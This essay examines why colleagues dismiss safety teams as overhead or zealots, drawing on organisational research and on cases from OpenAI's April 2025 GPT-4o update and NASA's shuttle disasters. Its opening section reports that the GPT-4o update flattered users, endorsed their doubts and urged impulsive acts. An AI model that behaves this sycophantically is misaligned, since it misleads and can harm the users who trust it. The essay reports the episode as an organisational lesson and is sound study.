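# How engineering cultures come to regard their safety teams as overhead or zealots

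## What a safety team is and how to tell whether it is taken seriously

A safety team is a group inside a firm whose job is to find and reduce harm from the firm's products or operations. Security engineers look for ways an attacker could break in. Compliance officers check that the firm follows the law. Trust and safety staff deal with abuse, fraud and harmful content on online platforms. At AI companies, researchers and evaluators test what a model might do, or help someone do, before its public release. Colleagues whose main job is to build and ship products sometimes come to regard the safety team as overhead, a cost with no benefit, or as zealots, people whose devotion to a cause has clouded their judgement. They may still invite the team to meetings and thank it for its input without changing what they planned to ship.

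From outside, that is hard to tell apart from an honest disagreement. In April 2025 OpenAI had an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, ready for release. It had done well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which measured ratings and usage among a small number of users who tried the new version. But OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had to choose between releasing an update that users seemed to like and holding it back because of a few people's impressions. It released the update on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them on to impulsive acts. OpenAI began restoring the old version on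 Monday, and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

The testers were model designers, and none of them had explicitly flagged sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, so this was not quite a case of a firm ignoring its safety team. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Still, it was their job to notice problems, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite the ones they found. Whether OpenAI took them seriously depends on the position such people hold in the firm, what their colleagues think of them, and whether the review they take part in can influence the decision.

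### Line and staff

Management writers divide a firm's units into line and staff. Line units make and sell the product. Staff units advise, check or support them, as lawyers, accountants and personnel departments do. Most safety teams are staff units, so they depend on other people for nearly everything they need.

A security review at a software firm can be superficial even if nobody is hostile to the reviewer. Her budget comes from an executive who could spend the same money on features. She relies on the product team for information, and if its engineers first mention a new payment system a week before launch, she has a week to review it. When she finds a flaw, she can describe the repair, but one of those engineers has to write it, and the engineer's manager promotes people for other work.

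There is a good deal of evidence that AI firms work this way. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of "responsible AI" work, which covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that firms often gave this work lower priority than the rest of AI development. The people doing it often had to work within timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams, which left time only for surface-level checks. Interviews were by far the most common method, so the evidence is mostly testimony about firms and seldom a measurement of what they spent or decided. The testimony is consistent, though, from the earliest studies in 2019 to those of 2025.

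The problem is much older than AI. In 1950 the sociologist Melville Dalton published a study of conflict between staff and line managers in American factories. The two groups differed in age, education and social standing, and the staff specialists made their careers by proposing changes to how line managers ran their departments. They were also unofficially expected to help senior executives learn of irregularities on the production floor, which made them less popular. Yet they needed the line managers' goodwill, because the higher staff posts went to people the line managers approved of.

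Acquisition Talk's *Staffs set up a hierarchy within a hierarchy* (2019) includes an extract from a book on defence management that describes a bind for staff. They must justify their existence, which they cannot do if line officers never accept their recommendations. But when an executive uses legal authority to act on the staff's judgement, line officers complain that someone is undermining them. The easiest way out is for staff to recommend what the line is already willing to do. A high acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that a safety team has influence, since the team may simply have learned to suggest only what others will accept.

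Some arrangements blur the division. Members of an embedded safety team sit inside a product or research group, attend its meetings and often report to its managers. A team with stop authority, the formal power to delay or block a launch, has some line power however it is classified on the organisation chart.

### What colleagues think of the team

Two security teams with the same budget and formal powers can be treated very differently because their colleagues think differently of them. Sociologists would say that one team has legitimacy and the other lacks it. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines legitimacy as a general perception that what someone does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of some group, and most later researchers have used this definition. Most research concerns how outsiders see a firm. A unit's legitimacy among the firm's own workforce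 is called internal legitimacy. *The Interplay between HQ Legitimation and Subsidiary Legitimacy Judgments in HQ Relocation* (Balogun, Fahy and Vaara, 2019) takes this term from earlier work on multinationals and explains it as acceptance of a unit by the firm's other units.

Suchman distinguished three forms.

- Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest. A product team welcomes the security review because a large customer will not sign a contract without one.
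- Moral legitimacy comes from approval. Engineers think it right that somebody checks how a chatbot answers a suicidal user, although the check does nothing for their own targets.
- Cognitive legitimacy comes from habit and taken-for-grantedness. Code has always gone through security review before release, nobody asks why, and a manager who wanted to skip the review would be the one with explaining to do.

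Pragmatic support is the easiest to win and probably the easiest to lose, since an argument based on customer demand stops working when the demand does. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside firms once customers visibly wanted it, and others in which staff used the threat of regulation to get funding. They also report that many practitioners warned that arguments based on profit tend to produce surface compliance.

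Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, judge an organisation that has passed a deliberate inspection to be less secure than one that people accept without thinking about it, because the next inspection might go differently. By that reasoning, a new safety team that must argue its case at every launch is in a weaker position than an old one whose review people take for granted, even if the new team has won every argument so far.

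A safety team may have the power to make people go through its process and still have very little legitimacy with them. Balogun and colleagues followed a multinational for close to three years while it moved its European regional head office. Staff in the British subsidiary thought the move was wrong, bad for them, and handled disrespectfully by managers. They complied, with cynicism and black humour, once headquarters had made clear that it would happen regardless. An office move is very different from a safety review, but most people who have worked in a large firm will have seen colleagues fill in a mandatory form in a similar mood.

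### Two ways to dismiss a team

Being seen as overhead and being seen as zealots are separate failures of a safety team's legitimacy within its organisation. Colleagues who call the team overhead deny that its work is useful, while those who call its members zealots deny that their judgement is sound.

A safety team can be regarded as overhead without being regarded as zealots, or the reverse. People in a company might like its compliance officers and trust their judgement, but think that their forms have never prevented anything and aren't worth the hours. That office is in danger of losing its budget. A group of AI safety researchers might build testing tools that the rest of the company values and uses every day, yet be ignored when it says a model is too dangerous to release, because colleagues believe it would say so about any model. That group can keep its budget for years without ever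 changing a launch.

Deephouse and colleagues describe a similar, older distinction. In 1984, Hirsch and Andrews separated performance challenges, in which critics accuse an organisation of failing to do what it exists to do, from value challenges, in which they question whether it should have that mission at all. Calling a safety team "overhead" is often a performance challenge. Calling its members "zealots" fits the value category less well, since a manager can share the team's aims entirely and still think its members have lost their sense of proportion.

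Colleagues sometimes have good reason to discount a safety team's reports. Deng and colleagues found more than 120 studies reporting that even people with responsible-AI duties often lacked the expertise to do them well. In one of those studies, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, and used the results to argue that a model was fair.

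### When the review exists and the decision ignores it

A firm can also keep a safety team that has no effect on what the firm does. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the standard account of how this happens. Meyer and Rowan distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its chart of offices, programmes and policies, from its daily work. They argued that organisations adopt parts of the formal structure because laws, professions and public opinion expect it, whether or not it helps the work. For example, as safety and pollution became public issues with their own professions and laws, organisations added programmes for them.

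A new office can conflict with an organisation's existing work. Activities that satisfy outside expectations can be "pure costs from the point of view of efficiency", in Meyer and Rowan's phrase, and general rules fit particular cases badly. The organisation could refuse the expectations or admit that its structure does not match its work, but it would lose support either way. Instead, it keeps the office and works as before, while managers avoid looking closely at whether the office affects the work. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Inspections become ceremonial, and goals shift from results to activities, so that hospitals count patients treated instead of patients cured. A decoupled safety team might report how many products it reviewed each quarter, but never how many it changed.

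Meyer and Rowan's argument is theoretical, and its main examples are schools and hospitals. They expected decoupling to be weaker where customers can easily judge the output, as with cars. A software firm's product may well be easy to judge too, but its safety team's output is harm that did not happen, which is much harder to inspect.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) later refined this idea for AI companies by distinguishing two gaps. In a gap between policy and practice, daily work has little to do with the written rule. In a gap between means and ends, people follow the rule faithfully, but it does little for the outcome. Deng and colleagues report that early studies often found decoupling between AI principles and engineers' work, while newer ones describe mandatory checklists, internal audits and risk thresholds that a product must meet before deployment. These measures narrow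 the first gap but may do little to close the second, and some practitioners in the same review feared that their own processes were turning into box-ticking.

Some of the gap between firms' principles and their practice is hypocrisy. Critics call it "ethics washing" when firms advertise their principles to improve their reputation. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) argues that publishing principles is harmless if the firm turns them into regular practice, and faults the failure to do so. But the gap can also exist when everyone is sincere. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that people who build AI systems often hold real ethical commitments, and that their profession, role and institution determine which concerns they bring into the design and which they narrow or put off. A manager can sincerely thank someone for raising a concern and still be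 unable to act on it within the targets the manager has to meet.

### A test for placation

A firm's decisions are a better guide than its sincerity, which is hard to observe and does little to settle the question. A firm takes a concern seriously when the concern can lead it to change a decision and give something up. If it responds with a meeting, a thank-you or a new committee and nothing changes as a result, it is placating the person who raised the concern.

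The test should look at safety work that would cost money or delay a launch, because that is when leadership pushed back in the cases Deng and colleagues describe. Almost any firm will accept a safety suggestion that does neither, such as an extra paragraph in the documentation.

A manager who weighs a safety team's warning and then rejects it can still be taking the team seriously. Every product carries some risk, delay can also do harm (sometimes to the users the safety team wants to protect), and a manager who stopped for every finding would ship nothing. If there is a record of the decision, it usually shows whether the warning was considered or politely brushed off. In a considered refusal, someone with the power to decide heard the warning before deciding, answered its substance, and could have said what evidence would have changed the decision. The outcome is weaker evidence than it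 looks, because it also depends on luck, however carefully the firm weighed the warning.

The test can miss some of a safety team's influence. If product managers drop a risky plan because they know what the team would say, the team has led the company to give something up, but there is no record of it. One overruled warning is therefore weak evidence that a team isn't taken seriously, though a long run of them is stronger evidence if there is no known case of the company giving something up on the team's advice.

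Five facts about a safety team make cases comparable. The first is its reporting line, the chain of managers who set its budget, pay and promotions, which shows who can punish an unwelcome finding. The second is what the team could stop, which shows whether it had to persuade anyone. The third is who controlled its resources, since an executive can withhold them from a review without ever rejecting its conclusions. The fourth is the words colleagues used about the team, which are the best available evidence of whether they saw it as overhead or as zealots. The fifth is what happened to one specific warning, which is a check on the other four because people can express general support without acting on it. The five facts for the GPT-4o update are as follows.

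| Fact to record | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| To whom the team reported | OpenAI's account does not say |
| What it could stop | Nothing on its own authority, as far as the account shows; the blocking safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Who controlled its resources | OpenAI's account does not say |
| How colleagues described it | "Vibe checks"; a "human sanity check"; "subjective flags" |
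| What happened to one specific warning | The company weighed it against good test results, launched, and began a full rollback four days later |

On this evidence, OpenAI overruled its testers rather than placating them. It considered the question directly and decided against them because the users who had tried the model liked it. This is the company's own account, written after the event, and it leaves room to doubt whether the testers' impression, however widely shared, could have outweighed a favourable A/B test under the rules of the time. OpenAI seems to have had the same doubt, because it then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. The promise is a change of policy. Evidence of a change in practice would be a later launch that OpenAI held back, despite good A/B results, because its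 testers disliked the model.

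## Why colleagues come to see safety staff as a cost or as moralists

If OpenAI had held back the GPT-4o update because its testers disliked it, the public would never have seen the version that flattered users. The product team would have had good test results and a delay to explain. Colleagues can often see how safety work has set them back, but they have to take its benefits on trust.

### Ten quiet years

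A clean record proves little, as an invented example shows. A firm faces a 5% chance each year of a $200 million incident, such as a large theft of customer data. It hires a safety team for $5 million a year, and the team cuts the chance to 2%. The expected loss falls from $10 million a year to $4 million, so the team saves $6 million a year on average, $1 million more than it costs.

Nobody at the firm can observe that average, only whether an incident happened. The chance of ten years with no incident is about 60% without the team (0.95 to the tenth power) and about 82% with it (0.98 to the tenth power), so a decade without an incident is more likely than not either way.

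An executive might start out thinking it equally likely that the team works as described and that it does nothing. After ten quiet years, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, would raise her confidence that the team works from 50% to 58%. She would need about 95 quiet years to become 95% sure. Bad luck could also mislead her, because even if the team works as described, the firm has an 18% chance of at least one incident in the decade. If that happens, her confidence should fall to 31%.

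If she closes the team, the saving appears in the next budget, and there is an 81% chance that nothing goes wrong in the following four years. By then she may have moved to another job, with a reputation for cutting $20 million of waste.

Real firms are in a worse position than this one because they don't know the 5% or the 2%. A safety team can offer other evidence, such as near misses or flaws it found before an attacker did, but a colleague who doubts the team can also doubt that those flaws would have led to harm. The same uncertainty makes bad teams hard to identify, since a team that achieves nothing still has a 60% chance of a clean record over ten years.

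### Why neglecting prevention seems to work

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a car company engineer who was talking about ordinary engineering work. The two researchers had done more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors to learn why programmes to improve maintenance, training and design so rarely lasted. They were not studying safety teams, but safety work competes for people's time in much the same way.

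In their model, output depends on the hours people work and on the capability of the process, which is the usable output each hour yields. Capability grows slowly as people invest time in it and declines if they stop, because machines wear, procedures go out of date, and trained people leave. When output falls below the target, managers and workers can respond in ways that set off four feedback loops.

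- Working harder: managers press for output, people put in longer hours, and the gap closes.
- Working smarter: managers invest in training, maintenance or better tools, and the gap closes months or years later.
- Shortcuts: people who have no more hours to give take them from prevention. Output rises at once, because capability has not yet had time to decay.
- Reinvestment: better capability frees time for more prevention, which improves capability again. The loop also runs in reverse, with poor capability leading to missed targets, more pressure and still less time for prevention.

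Shortcuts make things better at first and worse later. A software engineer who skips the documentation to finish on time has almost no trouble from it until she comes back to fix the bugs. Investment in prevention makes things worse at first, because output drops while people are in training or machines are down for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap, in which a firm under pressure keeps choosing the shortcut, loses capability, and comes under more pressure.

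Repenning and Sterman use an example to explain why managers often learn the wrong lesson. A manager needs six more hours of productive work a week from each person and increases the pressure. People find two hours by taking shorter breaks and spending less time on the web. They find the other four by skipping training and improvement work, which the manager can't see. Output rises by six hours' worth, so the manager concludes that people had been slacking and overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. When capability declines months later, too much time has passed for anyone to connect it with the skipped work, and the manager blames the staff again.

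Colleagues can make the same error about a safety team. If a launch slips the week after a security review, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame, although the cause may be a design choice made a year earlier.

The trap also affects who gets promoted. Firms that are often in crisis reward the people who rescue late projects, and those people get promoted and favour others like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that this was how to get the job. Executives with that history may not think much of a colleague whose best year is one in which nothing went wrong. Distrust of engineers led another firm to appoint "compliance managers" whose only job was to enforce a new development process. An engineer with no time to follow the process might find such a manager threatening.

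Two cases suggest that firms can break this pattern. The chemical company Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran less of the time. It used a role-playing game to let staff experience the early drop in performance and the later gain. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that took up the programme and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, tried the same approach. Its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, but pumps eventually ran for 58 months between failures instead of 12, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their earlier level.

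These were not controlled experiments, and plants that volunteer for a programme may differ from those that don't. Improvement was also easier to see at these plants than it is for most safety teams. The Lima refinery had more than 640 pump failures in 1991 and 131 in 1998. A firm that expects one serious incident every twenty years goes through the early drop in output but may never see the gain.

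Du Pont's programme was also vulnerable despite its visible success. One member of the modelling team predicted that as soon as the problems declined, the company would take people off the work and the problems would return. Corporate cost-cutting later shrank the workforce and limited the programme.

### The colleague who objects on principle

This explains why colleagues might see the safety team as a poor investment, but not why they might dislike its members. One explanation from social psychology is that a person who refuses on principle to do something implicitly criticizes everyone who did it. Monin (2007) noted that other people's moral conduct can lead us to compare ourselves with them on whether we know what is right and whether we have the will to do it. When a colleague objects to a launch, an engineer who approved it could come off worse in either comparison.

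In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) tested the idea in four experiments. In most of them, participants played detective, a task that Reinhart (2017) describes in detail in *Resenting moral rebels*. Participants saw photographs and descriptions of three burglary suspects. The experimenters had made the one black suspect the obvious choice by giving him a criminal record and no alibi. After accusing him, participants read a form that they believed another participant had filled in. This person had either accused the same man or refused to choose, on the grounds that it was offensive to make a black man the obvious suspect.

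People who had made the accusation themselves liked the rebel less than the obedient participant. Observers who had not done the task did not share this dislike. In the first experiment, which used a speech against one's own opinions instead of the detective task, observers preferred the rebel. In the third, people who disliked the rebel also tended to believe the rebel would dislike them. In the fourth, the dislike vanished among people who had first spent eight minutes writing about a personal quality they were proud of. The researchers took this to mean that the rebel had threatened participants' view of themselves.

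Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical review of the work, gives the statistics for each experiment. The table shows how much more the people who had done the task liked the obedient person than the rebel. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if there were no real effect. Psychologists usually want it below 0.05.

| Experiment | People analysed | Gap in liking, in standard deviations | p-value |
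|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Speech against own opinion | 60, including observers | 1.19 | 0.02 |
| 2. Detective task | 49, including observers | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 3. Detective task, men only | 117, including observers | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 4. Detective task | 48 in the two groups compared | 0.96 | 0.001 |
| Replication of 4, online, 2015 | 48 in the two groups compared | about 0.5 | 0.097 |

The groups were small, about a dozen people each in the second experiment. Replication Index argues that so many results just inside the usual significance threshold would be unlikely without questionable research practices. The replication, part of a project to repeat 100 psychology studies, counted as a failure because its overall test across three groups gave a p-value of 0.147. Monin objected that the replicators had swapped the eight-minute essay for a short online question. His objection is fair as it applies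 to the essay's effect, but it doesn't bear on whether people dislike rebels. The replication found a gap in dislike in the same direction, about half as large as in the original, but had too few people to settle the matter. The dislike is probably real and smaller than the first experiments suggested.

Participants may have felt uneasy about a task as unusual as a racist one before they met any rebel. Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, therefore studied eating meat, which most people do without a second thought. They asked 47 meat-eating students for three words that came to mind about vegetarians, and 47% gave at least one negative word, such as "preachy", "self-righteous" or "crazy". The students saw almost no moral difference between vegetarians and other people (0.32 points on a seven-point scale), but they expected vegetarians to see a difference of 2.89 points. The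 larger the difference a student expected, the more negative the student's words were (a correlation of −0.52).

A second study, of 255 students, tested whether thinking about vegetarians' judgment causes people to rate them more harshly. Half the students thought about how vegetarians judge meat-eaters before rating vegetarians, and half rated them first. The first group's ratings were slightly harsher, averaging 3.79 against 3.62 on a seven-point scale where higher is worse. Both averages are on the favourable side of the midpoint, and Minson and Monin describe the attitude as more ambivalent than hostile.

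Meat-eaters also overestimated how much vegetarians disapproved of them. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, they expected vegetarians to rate their morality at −1.14 on a scale from −3 to +3, but the vegetarians' actual rating was −0.33.

Later findings are mixed. Guidetti, Graziani and Cavazza (2022) found that meat-eaters and vegetarians were neutral or positive towards each other, and the result largely held up in a preregistered second study of 200 people. But *Non-Speciesist Language Conveys Moral Commitments to Animals and Evokes Do-Gooder Derogation* reports three British studies, with 1,409 people, in which meat-eaters were less keen to get to know someone who merely used wording that treats animals as moral equals, and thought the speaker less compassionate. Vegans liked such speakers more, but even they thought the wording conveyed arrogance.

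### From students to engineers

A safety engineer and a product manager may work together for years, so each can learn that the other is decent, whereas a student reading a stranger's form cannot. Many warnings also have no moral content. An engineer who reports that a login page fails to limit password guesses is accusing colleagues of an oversight at most.

The best evidence from workplaces is *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?* (Wellman, Mayer and colleagues, 2016). The researchers asked 239 working adults to recall a time when a coworker did something unethical and they did not object. Theft was the most common example, followed by rudeness and sexual harassment. Participants then rated the warmth of another colleague who had seen the same behaviour. The instructions varied whether this colleague had objected and whether he or she had formal authority.

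Among colleagues without authority, those who objected scored 4.10 for warmth on a seven-point scale, against 4.63 for those who kept quiet. Among colleagues with authority, objectors scored higher, at 4.43 against 4.00. Wellman and colleagues attribute this to role expectations, since people expect a boss to take a stand and a junior to go along. In two further experiments, the objector's authority also affected how willing people were to punish the objector with insults, pressure or unfriendliness.

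The penalty for junior objectors is less certain than the reversal. Its p-value was 0.052 when the researchers adjusted for how well the participant had got on with the colleague beforehand, and it was not significant at all without that adjustment. The effect of authority held in both analyses.

Colleagues may resent objections from safety staff less than they would from a fellow engineer, because objecting is part of the safety role. But most safety staff have no authority over the people they object to, and Wellman and colleagues found the penalty for objecting among people without such authority. If role expectations matter as much as they think, giving a safety team the authority to block a launch would also make its objections seem less presumptuous.

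Theft and harassment are clearly wrong, whereas people in a launch dispute usually disagree about how likely a harm is. An engineer who thinks the risk is tiny has no reason to feel guilty when someone objects. The laboratory findings probably carry over best to disputes in which the possible harm is grave and the people who want to go ahead have already endorsed the work. It is hard to tell someone that their model could help a terrorist without seeming to question their character. Colleagues can then use a dismissive label, such as "doomer" at AI companies, to respond to the speaker instead of the claim.

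### When the charge of overhead is accurate

Colleagues who call safety work a waste of time are sometimes right. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish safety work from the safety of work, which firms often confuse. Safety work is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits, forms, training and meetings. The safety of work is the outcome of people doing their jobs without getting hurt. This outcome is extremely hard to measure, so firms produce evidence of the activity instead. Rae and Provan argue that this makes safety work mainly a performance, which may or may not make anyone safer.

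They don't conclude that firms should stop performing safety for outsiders. A firm that can't convince its regulators and customers that it does enough for safety may be unable to operate. A form that protects no worker can still be worth filling in if a customer insists on it. Meyer and Rowan made much the same point about offices that organisations keep for the sake of outsiders. But the engineer filling in the form sees it as the safety team's idea of safety.

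*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) reports that even safety professionals often could not say what their tasks were meant to achieve. They spent much of their time on administration and on demonstrating safety to others, because their position made it hard to change the physical work. Line managers' objectives took priority over the safety professionals' advice. Some of the paperwork may therefore result from their lack of power, since a safety team can produce forms without anyone's permission.

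In 2018, Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make operational work safer. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three ways it arises. Duplication means that two activities do the same job, so at least one of them is unnecessary, as Rae pointed out on the podcast The Safety of Work. Generalisation means applying a rule where it doesn't belong, as when office staff must follow the protocols for high-risk field work. Over-specification turns a simple precaution into a bureaucratic procedure.

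Safety clutter builds up because adding a procedure is easy, especially after an accident, and firms seldom schedule a time to remove one. Provan (2020), in *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, added that anyone who proposes to drop a form looks as if they don't care about safety. He described a firm whose drivers had to file a plan of their route and rest breaks before each journey. The drivers went on filing these plans even after the firm fitted its vehicles with trackers that a control centre watched around the clock.

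Provan describes a mine where workers had to complete a risk card before each job. Managers told him they knew the system worked because people filled in the cards. He and the managers then read all the cards from one month, about 8,000. Only two named a hazard, and the same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so he did it.

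A low count does not by itself show that the checks are useless. Workers may have spotted hazards and dealt with them before they ticked the boxes, and a check that finds a problem once in 4,000 tries can still be worth doing if the problem is serious enough. The safety team in the example of the quiet decade could make that argument. At the mine, though, the check found a problem twice, and the worker eventually used the machine anyway.

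Clutter wastes hours and also makes dangerous jobs harder to recognize. Provan described firms that require a permit for high-risk jobs, find that it seems to help, and extend the requirement to every job. If one job in five is high-risk, four permits out of five are now for jobs that are not. People learn to fill them in quickly while thinking about something else, and the crew can no longer tell from a permit that a job is dangerous, because every job has one.

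A software company can do the same with a security questionnaire of 200 items, most of them irrelevant to the small internal tool that an engineer wants to release. If the reviewer later warns of a serious flaw in a different product, the engineer has already learned to pay little attention to the reviewer's messages. The questionnaire has reduced the safety team's limited credibility with its colleagues. Safety staff may also doubt the value of some of their work. Provan asked a safety department of about 150 people to rate about 25 of their own activities for how much they reduced risk, and more than half got a lukewarm score.

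It is less clear how much damage clutter does. Raheemy and colleagues held focus groups with 29 construction safety experts and spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites. They describe how low-value procedures absorb attention and breed cynicism, but acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that clutter directly causes serious injuries. They also warn that a firm that cuts procedures too broadly may lose some that protect people. The evidence comes mostly from building sites and heavy industry, where workers can often see the hazard. Engineers may be poor judges of which security checks are useless, because they have never seen the attacks those checks guard against.

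### How an ignored team comes to sound like zealots

These mechanisms can reinforce one another. A team that can't show what it has prevented needs other evidence of its work, and completed reviews are easy to count. More reviews create more clutter, and more colleagues come to regard the team as overhead. To save time, they involve it later, so it finds problems when a repair would delay the launch. By then, colleagues also give its objections less credence.

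If one of these objections is serious and the product team sets it aside, the person who raised it may repeat it in stronger terms to someone more senior. Once the technical case has failed, an appeal to conscience is an obvious next step, and colleagues who have already approved the launch will hear it as an accusation. If they are like the meat-eaters in Minson and Monin's survey, they will think it harsher than the speaker intends. *Why We Hate Moral Crusaders* (Pollock, 2011) reports Monin's view that one or two truly judgmental people can set off a vicious circle in which each side expects reproach from the other. Colleagues who already consider the speaker a zealot then discount the next warning before reading it.

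No study described here followed a team through the whole cycle. The step from being ignored to speaking louder is the least tested. Some teams instead learn to recommend only what line managers will accept, and some people leave. When a team does get louder, colleagues have trouble judging it, because a team that is right about a danger and a team that exaggerates would both raise their voices if ignored. To tell them apart, someone has to examine the evidence for the original warning, which takes time that a product team is least willing to give close to launch.

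## NASA's safety offices and the US Navy's submarine safety programme

Engineers raised the alarm before both of NASA's space shuttle accidents, while the safety staff said little. Challenger broke apart just after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts each time. Both official inquiries asked why NASA's safety offices had made so little difference, and the second compared them with a programme the US Navy set up after losing a submarine.

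### Nobody thought to invite them

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, held a teleconference with Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed them for NASA. The engineers warned that the cold weather forecast for the morning could harden the rings and cause a disaster. According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected calls for a delay.

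Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). The team that made the main decisions during the countdown had no safety member either. The commissioners called their chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program" because they realised, after many hours of testimony, that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

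Most of those staff worked for the people they were supposed to check. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing the shuttle for flight. The Chief Engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

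NASA had also let the safety workforce shrink at Marshall and at headquarters while the shuttle flew more often. After four test flights the agency had declared the shuttle "operational", and managers apparently thought routine flights needed less checking. A panel on crew safety, which had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, stopped work around 1980.

One of the cuts came in 1983 from the head of safety at Johnson Space Center in Houston, where the shuttle programme's managers were based. He submitted a change that ended most reporting of flight-safety problems and trends from centres such as Marshall, and later explained that the old requirements had not been productive for routine operations. His motive was reasonable, since much safety paperwork achieves nothing, but the change left the programme uninformed about problems with the boosters.

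The safety staff who remained missed a pattern in their own records. In the first nine shuttle flights, only one O-ring in the joints between booster segments had shown a problem. In the next 16, ending with Challenger's last flight, hot gas eroded or leaked past O-rings on more than half the missions. Marshall's quality director told the Commission that his staff had the figures but had never put them together, and that the pattern would have been obvious if they had.

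The trend began at about the time technicians doubled the pressure in the leak test, which was meant to show that the joints were safe. The commissioners thought the higher pressure was the likely cause, because it blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings and gave hot gas a path to damage them. NASA's head of space flight had heard the higher pressure described only as a remedy.

The Commission judged that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident, which is plausible but easy to say afterwards. Marshall's quality staff were badly placed and understaffed, but they already had the data. Five weeks after the accident, their problem reports still listed the joint as having a reliable backup seal, a classification NASA had withdrawn in 1982, and more staff might have repeated the mistake.

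### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reviewed the records of the Challenger disaster for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and attributed it to what she called the normalization of deviance. Her explanation differs from the usual account, in which engineers knew the danger and managers overruled them to keep to a schedule. The Rogers Commission partly supported the usual account, describing "a conflict between engineering data and management judgments".

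By this she meant that people come to accept, step by step, something their own standards originally ruled out. Under the original booster design, no hot gas was supposed to reach the O-rings. When a booster came back with a scorched ring, engineers treated it as a problem and studied it. They worked out how much erosion a ring could survive, found that the damage was within that margin, and formally recorded the risk as acceptable. The shuttle flew again without harm. Engineers could then compare the next scorched ring with the last one instead of the original design, and the range of damage they considered normal grew.

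Although managers got their way in the teleconference, Vaughan argued that the important decisions came earlier, over several years, and that working engineers at Thiokol and Marshall had taken part in them. Few people broke any rules. The engineers reviewed the evidence, signed the forms and passed their conclusions up the hierarchy, as NASA required. On the night before the launch, the engineers who wanted a delay were arguing against a position they had helped to establish.

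Their evidence was also weak by NASA's usual standards. The worst leak had followed the coldest launch, but gas had also leaked past a ring on one of the warmest launches. Managers who were used to calculations thought the evidence was closer to a hunch. OpenAI's managers faced a similar choice when GPT-4o's test results were good but a few testers thought the model "felt" slightly off.

The two explanations imply different remedies. If managers overruled engineers who knew better, a safety officer with the power to stop the launch could have sided with the engineers. That power might not have helped if nearly everyone had come to regard scorched rings as normal, because a safety officer who had worked for years with the same colleagues and data might have come to see them the same way. The unnoticed trend at Marshall fits the second explanation, but the teleconference fits the first better,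 since Thiokol's engineers objected and their executives overruled them. A safety team would need both the power to stop a launch and some way of noticing that its own standards had slipped.

### A safety office that the programme paid for

NASA created a safety office at headquarters in July 1986. The Rogers Commission had wanted the office's head to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA did not grant that authority, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Safety staff at the centres still got their funding from the programmes and centres they oversaw. In 1990 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, advised NASA to fund them centrally. NASA had still not done so when Columbia flew its last mission.

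By then the shuttle programme in effect bought safety work from the centres, so the amount of checking it received depended on its budget. The programme's managers were paying the people who might have to object to their plans. The Board also found that careers in safety had lost prestige, which would have made it harder to attract engineers whose objections would be taken seriously.

The safety staff also depended on the programme for information. They could not carry out detailed analyses of their own, so they had to either approve the engineers' work or argue against it in meetings where, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted, the engineers nearly always knew more. One division chief at Johnson represented the centre, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office. Before each launch, he ran headquarters' safety review of work on which he had advised the programme.

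In its first briefings to the Board, NASA had described a very different organisation, in which any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem. The gap fits what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Employees had the formal right to stop work, but neither the independence nor the evidence to use it against the programme.

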